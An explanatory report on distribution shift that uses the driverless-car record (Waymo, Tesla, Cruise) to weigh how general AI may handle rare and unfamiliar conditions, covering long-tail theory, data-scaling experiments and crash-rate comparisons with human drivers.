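# What the deployment record of driverless cars implies about distribution shift in general AI

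## Background: distribution shift and how driverless cars came into use

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a machine-learning system meets in training or testing and those it meets in use. Such a system learns from examples, and its developers usually assume that later inputs will resemble them. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a vision model that learned from daytime images and then has to work at night. Language models have the same problem. If a company tunes a chatbot on tidy written questions and then connects it to a telephone line, the input becomes half-finished speech with transcription errors, and the chatbot may do badly on questions it used to answer well.

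Driverless cars are the longest public test of how a learned system handles such differences. Google began its self-driving project in 2009. By August 2026 Waymo, the company that grew out of it, had driven more than 200 million miles fully autonomously, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Miles driven on public roads with no human driver in the vehicle are usually called rider-only miles. Researchers, companies and commentators have used this record to predict how more general AI systems will perform in unfamiliar conditions, but they disagree about which conclusions it supports.

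### Changed inputs and changed answers

Statisticians call a change in the inputs alone covariate shift. If x is the input and y the correct response, then p(x), the distribution of inputs, changes, while p(y|x), the probability of each response given the input, stays the same. For example, a pedestrian looks different at night but is still a pedestrian, and a customer who telephones instead of typing still wants the same answer.

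In concept shift, p(x) stays the same but p(y|x) changes. For example, a driver who has stopped at a red light at an empty junction may turn right in most of the United States, but in New York City only if a sign allows it. The correct response to the same camera image can therefore differ between the two places. For a language model, a clear example is a question about who leads a country. After a change of government, the question is worded the same but the old answer is wrong.

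The two kinds of shift need different remedies. When only the inputs change, the old training examples remain correct and developers can add new ones. But if the right response changes, training on the old examples makes the system respond wrongly. Developers then have to correct those examples or give the system another input, such as the name of the city or today's date, so that it can tell the two cases apart.

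Real cases often combine several kinds of shift. Hodge and colleagues list a car built for US roads and imported to Britain among the changes of input, since the vehicles, weather and road layout differ. But the British also drive on the left, so many of the correct responses differ too. In *A Concept for Efficient Scalability of Automated Driving*, Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2025) tabulate six kinds of shift and conclude that noticing a shift is more important in practice than naming its kind, because in complex tasks the process behind the data is often unknown or impossible to observe.

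### The long tail

The long tail is the many situations that are each rare but together make up a lasting share of what a system encounters. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 10,000 kinds of odd event on the road, and that a car encounters each kind once in 10 million miles on average. It would then encounter an odd event of some kind about once every 1,000 miles. A test programme of a million miles would miss about nine in ten of the kinds. Yet a fleet that drives 5 million miles a week would encounter about 5,000 odd events a week, and any particular kind about once a fortnight.

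Ullrich and colleagues call the real tail open because the world keeps changing, so it has no fixed list of 10,000 entries. This is one reason they regard driving datasets as inherently incomplete. Engineers often measure progress against rare failures in nines. Each added nine is a tenfold cut in the failure rate, such as going from 99% to 99.9% success.

### Who is driving, and where

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard known as J3016, defines six levels of driving automation, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). Only Levels 2 and 4 matter here. A Level 2 system steers, brakes and accelerates while a human driver supervises it and does the rest of the driving. Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which Tesla sells to private owners, is a Level 2 system.

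A Level 4 system does the whole driving task within set conditions, without needing a human to take over. If a part fails or the car reaches the limit of those conditions, the system has to bring the car to a safe state. SAE International's standard *J3016* (2021) gives an example in which the car turns on its hazard lights, moves to the shoulder, parks and summons help.

Miles driven at Level 2 and Level 4 therefore provide different evidence about distribution shift. At Level 2, an attentive driver corrects most of the system's mistakes before they have consequences, so a clean record is partly due to the driver. Waymo calls improving a driver-assistance system until it is fully autonomous "a false summit", arguing that human supervisors compensate for novel situations without noticing. Waymo has a commercial reason to hold this view, since its main US rival took that route, but its argument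 about evidence can be judged separately from that motive.

At Level 4, staff elsewhere can still send advice or instructions to a driverless vehicle. This is called remote assistance, and SAE International includes it among the ordinary functions of running a fleet.

The set conditions are called the operational design domain (ODD). They are the stated roads, areas, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the developer means the system to work. *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), a glossary entry from the British standards body BSI, also includes time of day and the presence or absence of particular road features. A geofence, a software boundary on a map that the vehicle may not cross, enforces only the geographical limits. A company can let its cars into a city but still keep them off its freeways, or take them off the road when it snows.

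A car can encounter distribution shift inside its ODD. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a traffic-sign detector in a car for the European market. A Chinese sign is outside the ODD, and a geofence is enough to deal with it. A rare European sign is inside the ODD, but the model may never learn it if only a few training images contain it. The model may also fail to learn a sign because its developers chose the training settings that gave the best overall score. A geofence could prevent these two failures only by excluding every road where such a sign might stand.

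Arguments about driverless cars often cite two kinds of public record, disengagement reports and software recalls. A disengagement occurs when a human takes over from the automated system or the system hands back control. For years, California required companies that tested there to report their disengagements annually. A software recall is a formal safety-defect filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. The usual remedy is a software update, which a robotaxi operator can install on its own fleet. The filing is useful to outsiders because it makes a description of the defect public.

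### From the first Google tests to late 2026

Google's early cars had a human behind the wheel, as did those of the rivals that followed. Google's project took ten years to cover its first 10 million autonomous miles and about one more year to cover the next 10 million, according to Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*. Google's parent company, Alphabet, turned the project into a separate firm, Waymo, in December 2016.

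In March 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. It was the first time an automated test car had killed a pedestrian. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the software had switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and that its designers had not accounted for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. The human operator, whose job was to catch such errors, was looking at a phone.

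Waymo opened rides with no human driver to the public in Phoenix in 2020, according to BGR's *Waymo Is Expanding Its Robotaxi Fleet To These Major US Cities*. It then expanded to San Francisco, where The Robot Report dates the first rides to August 2021 and the first fully autonomous ones to March 2022. The company expands in steps. Before it enters a new area, changes the vehicle or releases a safety-relevant update, it checks the system against the twelve acceptance criteria described in its *Safe to Deploy*.

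For a time, Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, looked like Waymo's equal. It began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in June 2022, and in August 2023 California regulators allowed both companies to sell rides across the city at all hours. Cruise lost its state permits that October, after one of its cars seriously injured a pedestrian. It never resumed paid driverless rides, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

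Waymo has grown rapidly since then. It reported "well over 100 million" fully autonomous miles in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), published that December, and more than 200 million eight months later, so a large part of the whole driverless record is very recent. Waymo added Denver, San Diego and Tampa at the start of September 2026, bringing the service to 14 cities by Compton's count in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (2026). Las Vegas opened two weeks later. In November, Potter counted 15 metropolitan areas in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo's own figure that month was 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026), but the difference may only reflect how neighbouring cities are grouped.

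By November 2026, Waymo was using freeways in five of its areas. California barred its driverless cars from the state's freeways from 11 November, after some had driven into active construction zones, and the company then restricted freeway driving in its other markets too (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026). The same month, Waymo issued two recalls that covered all 4,488 of its vehicles (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026).

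Tesla started later, building on a Level 2 system. It began robotaxi rides in June 2025 with 10 to 12 cars and a human supervisor in each. Its Austin fleet appeared to be running without supervisors only in August 2026, according to *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026). On 3 September the company claimed its first million unsupervised miles, up from 380,000 in late July (James, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*, 2026). On 2 December it announced 10 million autonomous miles, but Kothari noted that it did not make clear whether the total included supervised miles.

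By November Tesla was serving eight cities in Texas and Florida. Its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area still had drivers, according to Kothari's *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas*. Lambert (2026) estimates in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* that Waymo was still driving about seven times as many miles a week nationally as Tesla in late October. In China, Baidu's Apollo Go, Pony.ai and WeRide have put driverless taxis into commercial service in several large cities.

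### Three claims to test

People who use this history to draw conclusions about other kinds of AI usually rely on three claims. Each needs its own evidence, because any of them could be true while another is false.

One possibility is that the gap between training conditions and real conditions shrank inside the permitted domain. The natural test is to compare crashes per rider-only mile with a human benchmark, the estimated crash rate of human drivers on comparable roads in the same area. But crash rates miss some failures. A car that meets something strange may stop in the road and block an ambulance without hitting anyone, so incident reports matter too.

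Another is that the gap shrank through learning rather than through restrictions and human help. If a junction causes trouble, a company can retrain the system on it, remove it from the ODD, or have remote staff guide the car through it. Each of these may lower the crash rate, and it is impossible to tell from the crash rate alone which of them did. Waymo says it uses detailed maps alongside its trained models, as well as a separate onboard layer that checks every planned path against physical limits and traffic law. Srikanth Thirumalai, its vice president of onboard software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that safe deployment at scale takes more than better AI.

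The last claim is that the same would happen for general AI, meaning language models and the agents that developers build from them. An agent is a language-model system that uses tools to take actions over many steps. Agents often work without a stated domain, and nobody keeps a count of their failures comparable to a crash count. A car that misreads a lane closure on the way to the right address has a capability failure, in which the system pursues the intended goal badly. Agents may also show goal misgeneralization, in which the system stays competent in new conditions but pursues an unintended goal.

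Optimists hold that all three claims are broadly right. They credit the field-data loop, in which developers log events in use, train and test on them, and release an updated system. Waymo calls its version a data flywheel and says it lets the company address the long tail systematically. The company reports a more than tenfold reduction in serious-injury crashes compared with human drivers. Language models have far more users than robotaxis have passengers, so optimists expect the same loop to run faster for them.

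Pessimists respond that new kinds of failure are still appearing after 17 years of work on a single task. They attribute the success to narrow operating limits, detailed maps and people on call, and they expect a general system released without these supports to have no protection against the long tail of rare situations.

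## Theory and offline experiments: how fast does more data remove rare failures?

Optimists and pessimists disagree about how quickly the field-data loop can remove rare failures. In theory, the rate depends heavily on how many kinds of failure there are and how common each one is. Experiments on recorded and simulated driving provide some evidence about the actual rate, but they seldom measure the rarest failures directly.

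### The field-data loop, step by step

Suppose a car brakes late for a pedestrian because a parked vehicle hides the person's legs. The developer first has to detect this event among millions of uneventful miles. Waymo uses a trained model called the Critic to flag poor driving in the logs of its driverless fleet. According to Liu and Feng's *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (2024), Tesla has proposed shadow mode, which looks for moments when the software's choice differs from the human driver's. A crash or a hard stop is easy to detect, but if the car never registered the pedestrian and missed the person by luck, the log may show nothing unusual.

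The developer then needs more examples, because a model learns very little from a single recording. Mobileye, which sells driver-assistance and self-driving systems, describes its own tool for this, Meteor, in Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's *Driving The Long Tail* (2026). Meteor uses a vision-language model to propose what a group of failures has in common. It searches millions of hours of recorded driving with queries such as "Torso visible, no legs", and generates artificial video when it finds too few real examples. It then runs the current driving model on these examples. Meteor accepts the proposed explanation and passes the examples on for training only if the model does significantly worse on them than on average.

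Each retraining example needs a correct response, so Waymo generates a better alternative to what the car did and trains on that. It then replays the event in a simulator to check the fix. Developers also have to replay older events, because retraining can damage skills the model already had. Replay is complicated by the fact that the other drivers in the recording were reacting to the old software. If the new software brakes earlier, the simulator has to predict what the car behind would have done.

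In the last step, Waymo releases the update after it passes the company's safety review. The updated fleet then produces new logs, and the cycle starts again. Waymo argues that no amount of simulation or test driving can replace this fully autonomous experience. The company has an interest in that conclusion because it has more such experience than its US rivals. Its account also gives no figures for how often a flagged failure returns after an update.

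### Two kinds of tail

Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, illustrates the difficulty with two invented cases (Koopman, 2018). In both, a car meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles, and the company tests for a billion miles, so it records about 1,000 surprises.

In the first case there are 100 types of surprise, and each occurs once every 100 million miles. In a billion miles of testing, the company sees each type about ten times and, with luck, fixes them all. In the second case there are 100,000 types, and each occurs once every 100 billion miles. The company sees only 1% of them in the same billion miles. If it fixes every type it has seen, the car will go 1.01 million miles between surprises instead of 1 million.

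Koopman assumes that all the types in each case are equally common. Real failures probably include a few common types and a great many rare ones. A simple way to describe this is a power law, in which the frequency of the r-th most common type is proportional to 1/r^β. When β is 2, the tenth most common type is a hundredth as common as the first. A smaller β gives a heavier tail, in which rare types make up more of the total.

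The table shows the share of the original risk that remains in Koopman's two cases and under two power laws. It assumes that a surprise of some type occurs every million miles, and that engineers fix each type perfectly the first time it appears.

| Distribution of types | After 100 million miles | After 1 billion | After 10 billion | After 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 equally common types | 37% | under 0.01% | about 0 | about 0 |
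| Power law, β = 2 | 7% | 2% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Power law, β = 1.25 | 43% | 27% | 17% | 11% |
| 100,000 equally common types | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

Under a power law, progress is fast at first because the common types appear early. Each further tenfold cut in risk then takes 100 times as many miles when β is 2, and 100,000 times as many when β is 1.25. New types keep appearing. When β is 2, the first 1,000 surprises include about 44 types and the first 100,000 include about 440. Early results are also a poor guide to later ones. After 100 million miles, risk is lower under the power law with β = 2 than with 100 equally common types, but after a billion miles it is far higher.

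A company can estimate the chance that its fleet's next odd event will be of an unseen type, even without knowing how common the rare types are. The Good-Turing estimate of this chance is the number of types seen exactly once divided by the total number of events. Suppose a fleet logs 20 odd events. Seven involve double-parked vans, five involve fallen branches, three involve police directing traffic, and the other five are each of a type seen only once. The chance that the next odd event is of a new type is then about 5/20, or 25%.

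In Koopman's first case, almost no type appears only once in 1,000 surprises, so the estimate is close to zero. In his second, about 990 types appear only once, so the estimate is 99%. The method assumes that future events come from the same mixture as past ones, so it is of little use for a new city. The estimate also depends on how finely engineers divide events into types, and it gives a scraped bumper the same weight as a death.

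Some indirect evidence suggests that driving has a heavy tail. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025) fits a modified power law to the movements of human-driven and automated vehicles in datasets from several countries. The average fit is close (an R² of about 0.97, where 1 is perfect) and far better than that of the bell curves modellers often use. But the study measures how far drivers depart from typical behaviour, not the types of failure in a driving system, which could follow another distribution. Koopman himself put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" in his 2018 slides.

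In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* (2026), Koopman points out that even ordinary things can combine in ways that change the right response. If a pedestrian rests a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign, the car should stop, let the person cross if they want to, and then go. If a construction worker is holding the pole, the car should stay stopped until the worker turns the sign to "slow". A training set may contain thousands of people, poles and stop signs but few examples of a construction worker holding a stop sign.

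The number of such combinations grows very quickly. Twenty yes-or-no features of a scene give more than a million. *What's Hard About Long Tails?* argues on these grounds that fixing problems one at a time will never push the failure rate close to zero, because each problem differs in kind from the others. This is too strong as a general claim, because a model that has learned the parts of a scene may handle a new combination without having seen it. Experiments are needed to show whether driving models do this.

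### Why finding a failure may not be enough to fix it

The table assumes that one example of each type is enough. Liu and Feng argue that the main difficulty is learning from rare examples, whether or not the distribution has a long tail. They call this the curse of rarity.

Training changes a neural network's parameters in small steps. For each step, the software uses a batch of examples to estimate the gradient, the direction of change that would improve performance fastest. Liu and Feng consider a safety skill for which ordinary driving examples contribute nothing to the gradient on average but still add random noise. If a fraction 10^−r of the examples is safety-critical, an estimate that uses all the data has at least 10^r times the variance of one that counts only the critical examples. With one critical example in a million, the variance is at least a million times larger.

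The theorem also assumes that critical and ordinary examples produce gradients of about the same size. According to the paper, this holds roughly at the start of training, and neither assumption has to hold exactly in practice. The paper also reports that standard methods for unbalanced data can handle ratios of up to about 1,000 to 1, while the ratios in safety-critical driving often exceed a million to 1. The imbalance grows as a car gets safer, because a safer car produces fewer critical examples to learn from.

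However, the shape of the tail does matter to the field-data loop because it affects how many failures are left to find, while rarity affects how hard it is to learn from each one. Koopman's two cases have the same overall rarity, one surprise per million miles, but the loop succeeds in only one of them.

Liu and Feng suggest three remedies. The first is to train mainly on rare events, and only this one relies on the field-data loop. The second is to use models that reason and generalize better, since people learn to drive in under 100 hours. The third is to make dangerous situations less frequent, for example through defensive driving rules or roadside sensors.

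In *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) build a small artificial learning problem in which 90% of the examples are of one common type. These examples have two equally correct answers, as when a driver can pass an obstacle on either side, but the data shows only one of the two each time, chosen at random. The other 10% are rare examples, each with one correct answer, and their frequencies follow a power law.

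The learner therefore receives contradictory answers to the common examples, and these keep disturbing what it has learned about the rare ones. After T training examples, the signal about a rare type with probability p has grown in proportion to pT, and the noise in proportion to the square root of T. For the signal to stand out, T has to be proportional to 1/p², so a type that is ten times rarer needs 100 times as much data.

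When β is 2, the error in this model falls as T^(−1/4), so a tenfold cut needs 10,000 times the data. If one sighting of each type were enough, the same cut would need 100 times the data. When β is 1.25, the error falls as T^(−0.1), and a tenfold cut needs 10 billion times the data. Mobileye says language models improve about this slowly, with exponents under 0.1, but the driving studies described below found larger exponents.

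The calculation is for a network with one hidden layer and ordinary training, and the claim that deeper networks would do worse is a conjecture. Mobileye also has a commercial interest, since it presents Meteor as the way around the problem. Raising the share of rare examples in training does follow from the model as a remedy, because it directly strengthens the signal. But Mobileye goes further and claims that the long tail is "enumerable once you have the right semantic tools", whereas Koopman thinks the number of edge cases is effectively infinite. Mobileye's post describes examples that Meteor found but gives no failure rates from before and after they were used.

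### One failure at a time, or a nine at a time

NVIDIA, which sells chips and software for developing self-driving cars, also favours a more active search for failures. *Stop Reactively Patching Your Model Every Time* (Chang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compares two versions of the loop. In the reactive version, developers wait for a failure and fix that one scenario. In the proactive version, they identify the skill that failed and try to fix every scenario that requires it.

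The model starts with M equally common scenarios that the system cannot handle. One scenario comes up at random in each round, and if it is still unsolved, the developers fix it with probability p. The expected number of rounds needed to fix all of them is (M/p) × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/M). This is the coupon collector's problem, in which someone who collects cards from random packets spends most of the time waiting for the last few.

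With 1,000 scenarios and a 50% chance of success, fixing every scenario takes about 15,000 rounds. The first 500 fixes take about 1,400 rounds, and the last one takes 2,000 on average. If the scenarios fall into 100 groups of ten, and one fix can solve a whole group, the proactive version needs fewer rounds even if its attempts succeed only 7% as often as reactive ones.

The result depends on such groups existing. Chang and colleagues accept that reactive fixes may be enough when failures are few and countable, or have little in common. Their main driving example is weak. They cite a fatal 2023 crash in which a Tesla hit a parked fire truck, and infer from the lack of later reports that Tesla fixed that specific problem. They present a 2025 case involving a stopped school bus as the same underlying failure in the same system. But according to the news headlines in their references, the first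 car was using Autopilot and the second hit child-sized dummies while using Full Self-Driving, so the two cases may involve different software.

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, proposes a simpler model, the march of nines. In Patel's interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he says, "Every single nine is the same amount of work." A demonstration that works 90% of the time has only the first nine. He estimates that Tesla gained two or three nines during his five years there, or one every 20 to 30 months. He was speaking from memory and was unsure of the number, and the system had a human supervisor.

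If there were a fixed set of equally common failures, we would expect each additional nine of reliability to take the same amount of work. In the NVIDIA model with 1,000 scenarios, each tenfold cut in the failure rate takes about 4,600 rounds, whether it is the first or the third. Each new failure takes longer to find, but fixing it removes a larger share of the remaining risk.

If the failure rate instead follows a power law, falling as the amount of data to the power −α, each additional nine of reliability multiplies the data needed by 10^(1/α). That is 100 times when α is 0.5, 10,000 times when it is 0.25 and 10 billion times when it is 0.1.

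The two models can be hard to tell apart over a few years because fleets grow. Suppose a company's total mileage doubles every year. Under a power law with an α of 0.5, it would gain a nine about every 6.6 years, which looks like steady progress. With an α of 0.1, each nine would take about 33 years. Once the fleet stops growing exponentially, progress slows under the power law, but the march of nines continues at the same pace. Distinguishing the models therefore requires knowing how much data each nine used, as well as how long it took. Better methods complicate the comparison because they can reduce failures without new data.

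### Scaling experiments

Researchers have measured how driving models improve with data, mostly in two kinds of offline test. In an open-loop test, the model predicts a path from a recorded drive, and researchers measure how far the predicted path is from the one the human took. The prediction has no effect on what the model sees next. In a closed-loop test, a simulator carries out the model's decisions, so a small steering error changes the next image and can lead to a larger error.

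Open-loop tests cannot show whether a car would recover from its own mistakes, and they penalize safe choices that differ from the human's. Closed-loop tests avoid the first problem, but only include situations and reactions that the simulator can produce. Both kinds are usually too small to measure very rare failures. If a model passes 100 simulated scenarios without a failure, its true failure rate on such scenarios could still be as high as 3%, at the 95% confidence level. By the same arithmetic, measuring very rare failures on real roads takes hundreds of millions of miles of testing.

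The largest of these studies is by Waymo, which benefits if more data and computing power make its cars better. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained 84 models on up to 447,000 hours of driving by Waymo's human safety drivers. Each model used five seconds of history to predict how the car and other road users would move over the next 11 seconds. The models received positions, speeds, road layout and traffic lights that other software had already extracted, so the study did not test whether a model could recognize an unfamiliar object.

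The prediction error fell as a power law of computing power, towards a constant floor. Baniodeh and colleagues think this floor is more likely due to the limited dataset, overlapping examples and simplified inputs than to the unpredictability of other people. They found that the best driving model for a given amount of computing is about 50 times smaller than the best language model, and needs correspondingly more data. They suggest that this is partly because most driving data is uninformative, such as examples of driving straight ahead.

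The researchers then ran the models in 30-second simulations. A run failed if the car caused a collision, or if it made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. The number of failures fell as computing power increased, again towards a floor. This is the best evidence among these studies that open-loop gains carry over to closed-loop driving. But the failure count combines collisions with differences in driving style, and the experiment does not isolate the effect of data because model size and data increased together. The researchers also caution that their range of computing power was too narrow to establish a power law for these failures.

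NVIDIA's main study, *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Naumann, Gu and colleagues, 2025), isolated the effect of data and was less encouraging. It trained a simple end-to-end model, which turns camera images directly into a path, on between 16 and 8,192 hours of driving from more than ten countries, and tested it in areas the training data did not cover. The error in the car's predicted position after three seconds also fell towards a floor, with an exponent of about 0.4.

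After training on 8,192 hours of data, cutting the error by a further 1% would take an estimated 4,000 more hours, a 3% cut 29,000 and a 5% cut 273,000. On the fitted curve, even unlimited data would reduce the error by only about 7%. But this limit applies to one small model, and a larger one reached the same accuracy with about 3,000 hours. The error measure is also only loosely related to safety. The average error was 0.91 metres, so a 5% cut is less than 5 centimetres, and more than 90% of the examples involved only keeping in lane.

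In simulation, more data stopped helping early. Naumann and colleagues measured how far the car drove on two quiet highways before it left the drivable area. The distance rose until the training set reached 256 hours, then levelled off at about one kilometre. A larger planning module did not help. Naumann and colleagues attribute this partly to covariate shift that the car itself creates. The human drivers in the training data rarely drifted towards the edge of the road, so the model had few examples of how to steer back. More recordings of good driving add little here. Training on recoveries, or in a simulator where the model's own mistakes play out, addresses the problem more directly. Waymo now trains in such a simulator.

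*Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a third study, partly by the Chinese carmaker Li Auto, also found a gap between the two kinds of test. It used up to 4 million examples from about 30,000 hours of driving. Open-loop error fell with an exponent of 0.188, so ten times the data reduced it by about 35%. At that rate, a tenfold cut would need about 200,000 times the data. In simulation, the safety score rose quickly until somewhere between 200,000 and 700,000 examples, then more slowly.

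The same study contains the most direct test of the field-data loop. The researchers added examples of two types of scenario that the model handled badly, while keeping the whole training set at 2 million examples. For joining a highway from a side road, an increase from 643 examples to 2,569 cut the error by 23%. By the study's overall curve, a cut of that size would take about four times as much data of every kind. For the other type, an increase from 4,972 examples to 21,836 cut the error by 33%. Targeted data is far more efficient than general data, at least for failures that developers have already identified and for which they can find a few thousand examples.

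Zheng and colleagues also left two types of scenario out of training. One required the car to move around an obstacle at highway speed. A model trained on 50,000 examples did worse on this than on similar scenarios it had trained on, but with 2 million examples it did better on the unseen type. They conclude that the model had combined two skills it learned separately, driving fast and steering around obstacles at low speed. This is evidence against the view that developers have to find and fix every combination individually. However, it covers only two combinations of familiar parts, and the correct response followed from those parts, whereas in Koopman's stop-sign example the combination changes the correct response.

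Later work has looked for ways to get more from each example. *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems* (Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues, 2026), co-authored by NVIDIA researchers, divides the data into categories, measures how much each improves a score based on driving rules, and adds data from whichever helps most. This method beat other ways of choosing data while using up to 80% less of it. Recorded driving normally teaches a model only which action the driver took. *DriveVLA-W0* (2025) also trains the model to predict how the scene will develop, which gives it much more to learn from. If such methods keep improving, the exponents from the earlier studies will understate what a given amount of data can achieve.

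### Moving to a new city

A new city is a distribution shift that developers can test in advance, but many published results do not include such a test. For example, *CityGen* (2026) points out that the standard test on the public nuScenes dataset, which contains driving from Boston and Singapore, uses both cities for training and evaluation.

Models do much worse when researchers train them in one city and test them in another. In *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026), a planner trained only on Boston data had an average path error of 0.61 metres in Boston and between 1.06 and 1.32 metres in three districts of Singapore. Its collision rate in the test rose from 0.01% to between 0.10% and 0.51%. Adapting the model during the test recovered between 10% and 36% of the lost accuracy, depending on the district. Singapore is a hard case because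 traffic there keeps to the left, unlike in Boston.

Better training can reduce the loss without any data from the new city. *RoCA* (2025) adds a module that more than halves the collision rate of a Boston-trained model in Singapore, to 0.211%. *To Route or to Adapt?* (2026) tunes a planner on three of the four cities in the nuPlan dataset and tests it on the fourth. With Singapore as the fourth, the planner's average sideways error fell by 35%, from 8.64 metres to 5.60, which is still wider than a traffic lane.

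*Planning with Adaptive World Models for Autonomous Driving* (2024) found almost no loss in a new city. Its planner scored 96.55 in simulated driving in Las Vegas after training on data from Pittsburgh, Boston and Singapore, and 96.61 when the training data included Las Vegas. The planner follows hand-written driving rules and uses a learned model only to adjust them to local behaviour, so it has less to relearn. Las Vegas also resembles two of the training cities more than Singapore resembles Boston. According to *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), the method still needs recordings of local traffic to calibrate its model of other drivers.

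Robotaxi companies can collect such recordings before they open a service, and Waymo's detailed maps give its cars the local road layout in advance. Tests that run a model in a city with no local data are therefore harsher than a normal launch, and their collision rates do not predict those of a robotaxi service.

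## Crash-rate studies: are driverless cars safer where they operate?

Comparing driverless cars' crashes per mile with those of human drivers is the most direct test of whether the cars can handle the conditions they are permitted to drive in. Only Waymo publishes enough mileage for this test, so we can infer little from the results about Tesla or other operators. Waymo's cars are in far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas. There is much less evidence on deaths, and it is unclear whether Waymo's advantage has grown with experience.

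### How researchers build the comparison

The crash counts come from NHTSA's Standing General Order, which has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles since 2021. A company that runs Level 4 cars must file a report if the automation was engaged within 30 seconds of the crash. At first the order covered almost any physical contact, but since June 2025 companies can leave out some injury-free crashes that cause less than $1,000 of damage. The order does not require companies to report their mileage, but Waymo publishes its own.

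Human drivers report much less. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger's *Rise of the machines* (2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), lists 372 reported crashes on public roads for Waymo's driverless cars between July 2021 and December 2024, or about 7.4 per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had about 4.1 police-reported crashes per million miles. Most of the 372 crashes were too minor for an ordinary driver to report, so a direct comparison would misleadingly make Waymo look almost twice as dangerous.

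Waymo deals with this by counting only crashes that injure or kill someone or set off an airbag. It counts them regardless of fault and includes injuries to people outside its cars. The human benchmark comes from state police records and estimates of miles driven in the same counties. It covers passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways.

The benchmark counts crashed vehicles because a crash often involves more than one. In 2022, US police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles over 3.2 trillion miles of driving, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. The second rate is the right one to compare with a fleet's, because when a Waymo collides with another car, Waymo's rate includes the crash but not the other car's miles.

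Waymo then corrects for injury crashes that are never reported to police, which NHTSA estimates are 32% of the total. It divides the police-recorded number by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. Without this correction, Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. Waymo doesn't correct the counts of airbag or serious-injury crashes this way.

The last adjustment reweights the benchmark by where the cars drive. Suppose human drivers have two injury crashes per million miles in a city's suburbs and eight in its centre, and do 90% of their driving in the suburbs. Their average is 2.6, but if Waymo does half its driving in the centre, the fair benchmark is 5. Waymo cannot adjust for time of day in the same way, because the public mileage data are annual averages.

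### Waymo's results through June 2026

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles in the five areas it analyses. Compared with the human benchmark, it reports 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death, 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag deployed and 82% fewer injury crashes. The table gives Waymo's figures for injury crashes of any severity.

| Area | Rider-only miles (millions) | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
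|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |
| All areas | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

Waymo's crash rate varies much less between cities than the human benchmark does, so the large reductions in San Francisco and Atlanta are mainly due to the high benchmarks there.

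The reduction also differs by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected at the human rate. They had two single-vehicle injury crashes, compared with 72 expected, and seven injury crashes with pedestrians, compared with 93 expected. Front-to-rear crashes had the smallest reduction of the types Waymo lists, at 48%, with 88 crashes compared with 169 expected.

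*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed paper by Waymo researchers, covers the first 56.7 million miles. It found that the rate of injury crashes at intersections was 96% below the human benchmark, with a 95% confidence interval from 87% to 99%. None of the 11 crash types was significantly more common than among human drivers.

### Checks by insurers

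IIHS, which US car insurers fund, took a different approach to the reporting problem. Teoh and colleagues read the descriptions of 977 separate incidents that Level 4 operators had reported from July 2021 to December 2024. They removed those that were not real crashes, did not happen on a public road or did not involve the automation. For the rest, they asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police, ignoring damage to expensive sensors. They judged 159 to be reportable or possibly reportable, of which 64 involved driverless Waymos.

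In the study, Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, a rate 68% lower (confidence interval 60% to 75%). Its injury-crash rate was 81% lower. The study did not correct the human figures for underreporting, so it probably understates Waymo's advantage.

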